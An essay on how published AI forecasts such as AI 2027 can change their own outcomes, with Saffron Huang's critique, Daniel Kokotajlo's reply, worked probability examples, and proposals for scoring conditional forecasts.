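A forecast about AI can affect its own outcome by influencing the people who build and regulate AI. After *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In a Reboot podcast interview, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she objects that the scenario makes the future seem inevitable and gives readers little idea of what they could do about it. One of her friends in AI safety found it discouraging. She compares such forecasts to hype in venture capital, where investors' belief in a product can bring in enough money to make it win.

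Huang reports that Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the authors didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they had that much influence. They planned to publish recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. They also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence, and asked why they hadn't waited to publish the scenario together with the recommendations.

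A forecast can become wrong, as well as right, because people act on it. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 40% would lower the risk to 20%, making the forecast too high. The only forecast that would stay correct is about 27%, which would lower the risk by about 13 points, to 27%.

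A forecast that makes the event more likely can have more than one correct value. Suppose AGI by 2030 has a 20% chance without a race between companies and an 80% chance with one, and that companies will start a race if a respected forecaster puts the chance above 50%. She would be right whether she published 20% or 80%. She can't choose between them on accuracy alone, which is a good argument for Huang's view that forecasters share responsibility for the result. It is a weaker argument against publishing at all, since people can't take precautions against a danger they haven't been told about.

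A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. A condition such as the AI Futures Project's "no substantial deliberate slowdown" avoids part of this problem, because the forecast isn't wrong if it provokes such a slowdown. But the condition still holds if the forecast leads people to speed up AI development, so it doesn't exclude a race that the forecast causes.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Someone has to decide what counts as a slowdown, for instance whether a few months' delay at one company is enough. As Sempere points out, if a high estimate of a risk leads people to reduce the risk, nobody can settle a forecast of what would have happened if they had not acted.

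The cases that can be scored may also be a misleading sample. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that without a slowdown the chance of catastrophe is 90% if it is dangerous and 10% if it is fairly safe. If nobody slowed AI down in either case, the overall chance would be 50%. But suppose governments slow it down in 80% of the dangerous cases and none of the safe ones. Most of the remaining cases are then safe, and the chance of catastrophe across the remaining cases is (0.1 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%)/0.6, or 23%. A forecaster who wants a good score on "if there is no slowdown" should say 23%, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know the 50% figure.

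Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring partly for questions that can't be scored against an outcome. Two groups predict each other's answers, so the method can be used even for questions about a policy that no government ever adopts. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to compare policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of an event alone whether a particular measure would change that chance. She needs one probability with the measure and one without it, though once she decides, only one of them can be checked against what happens.
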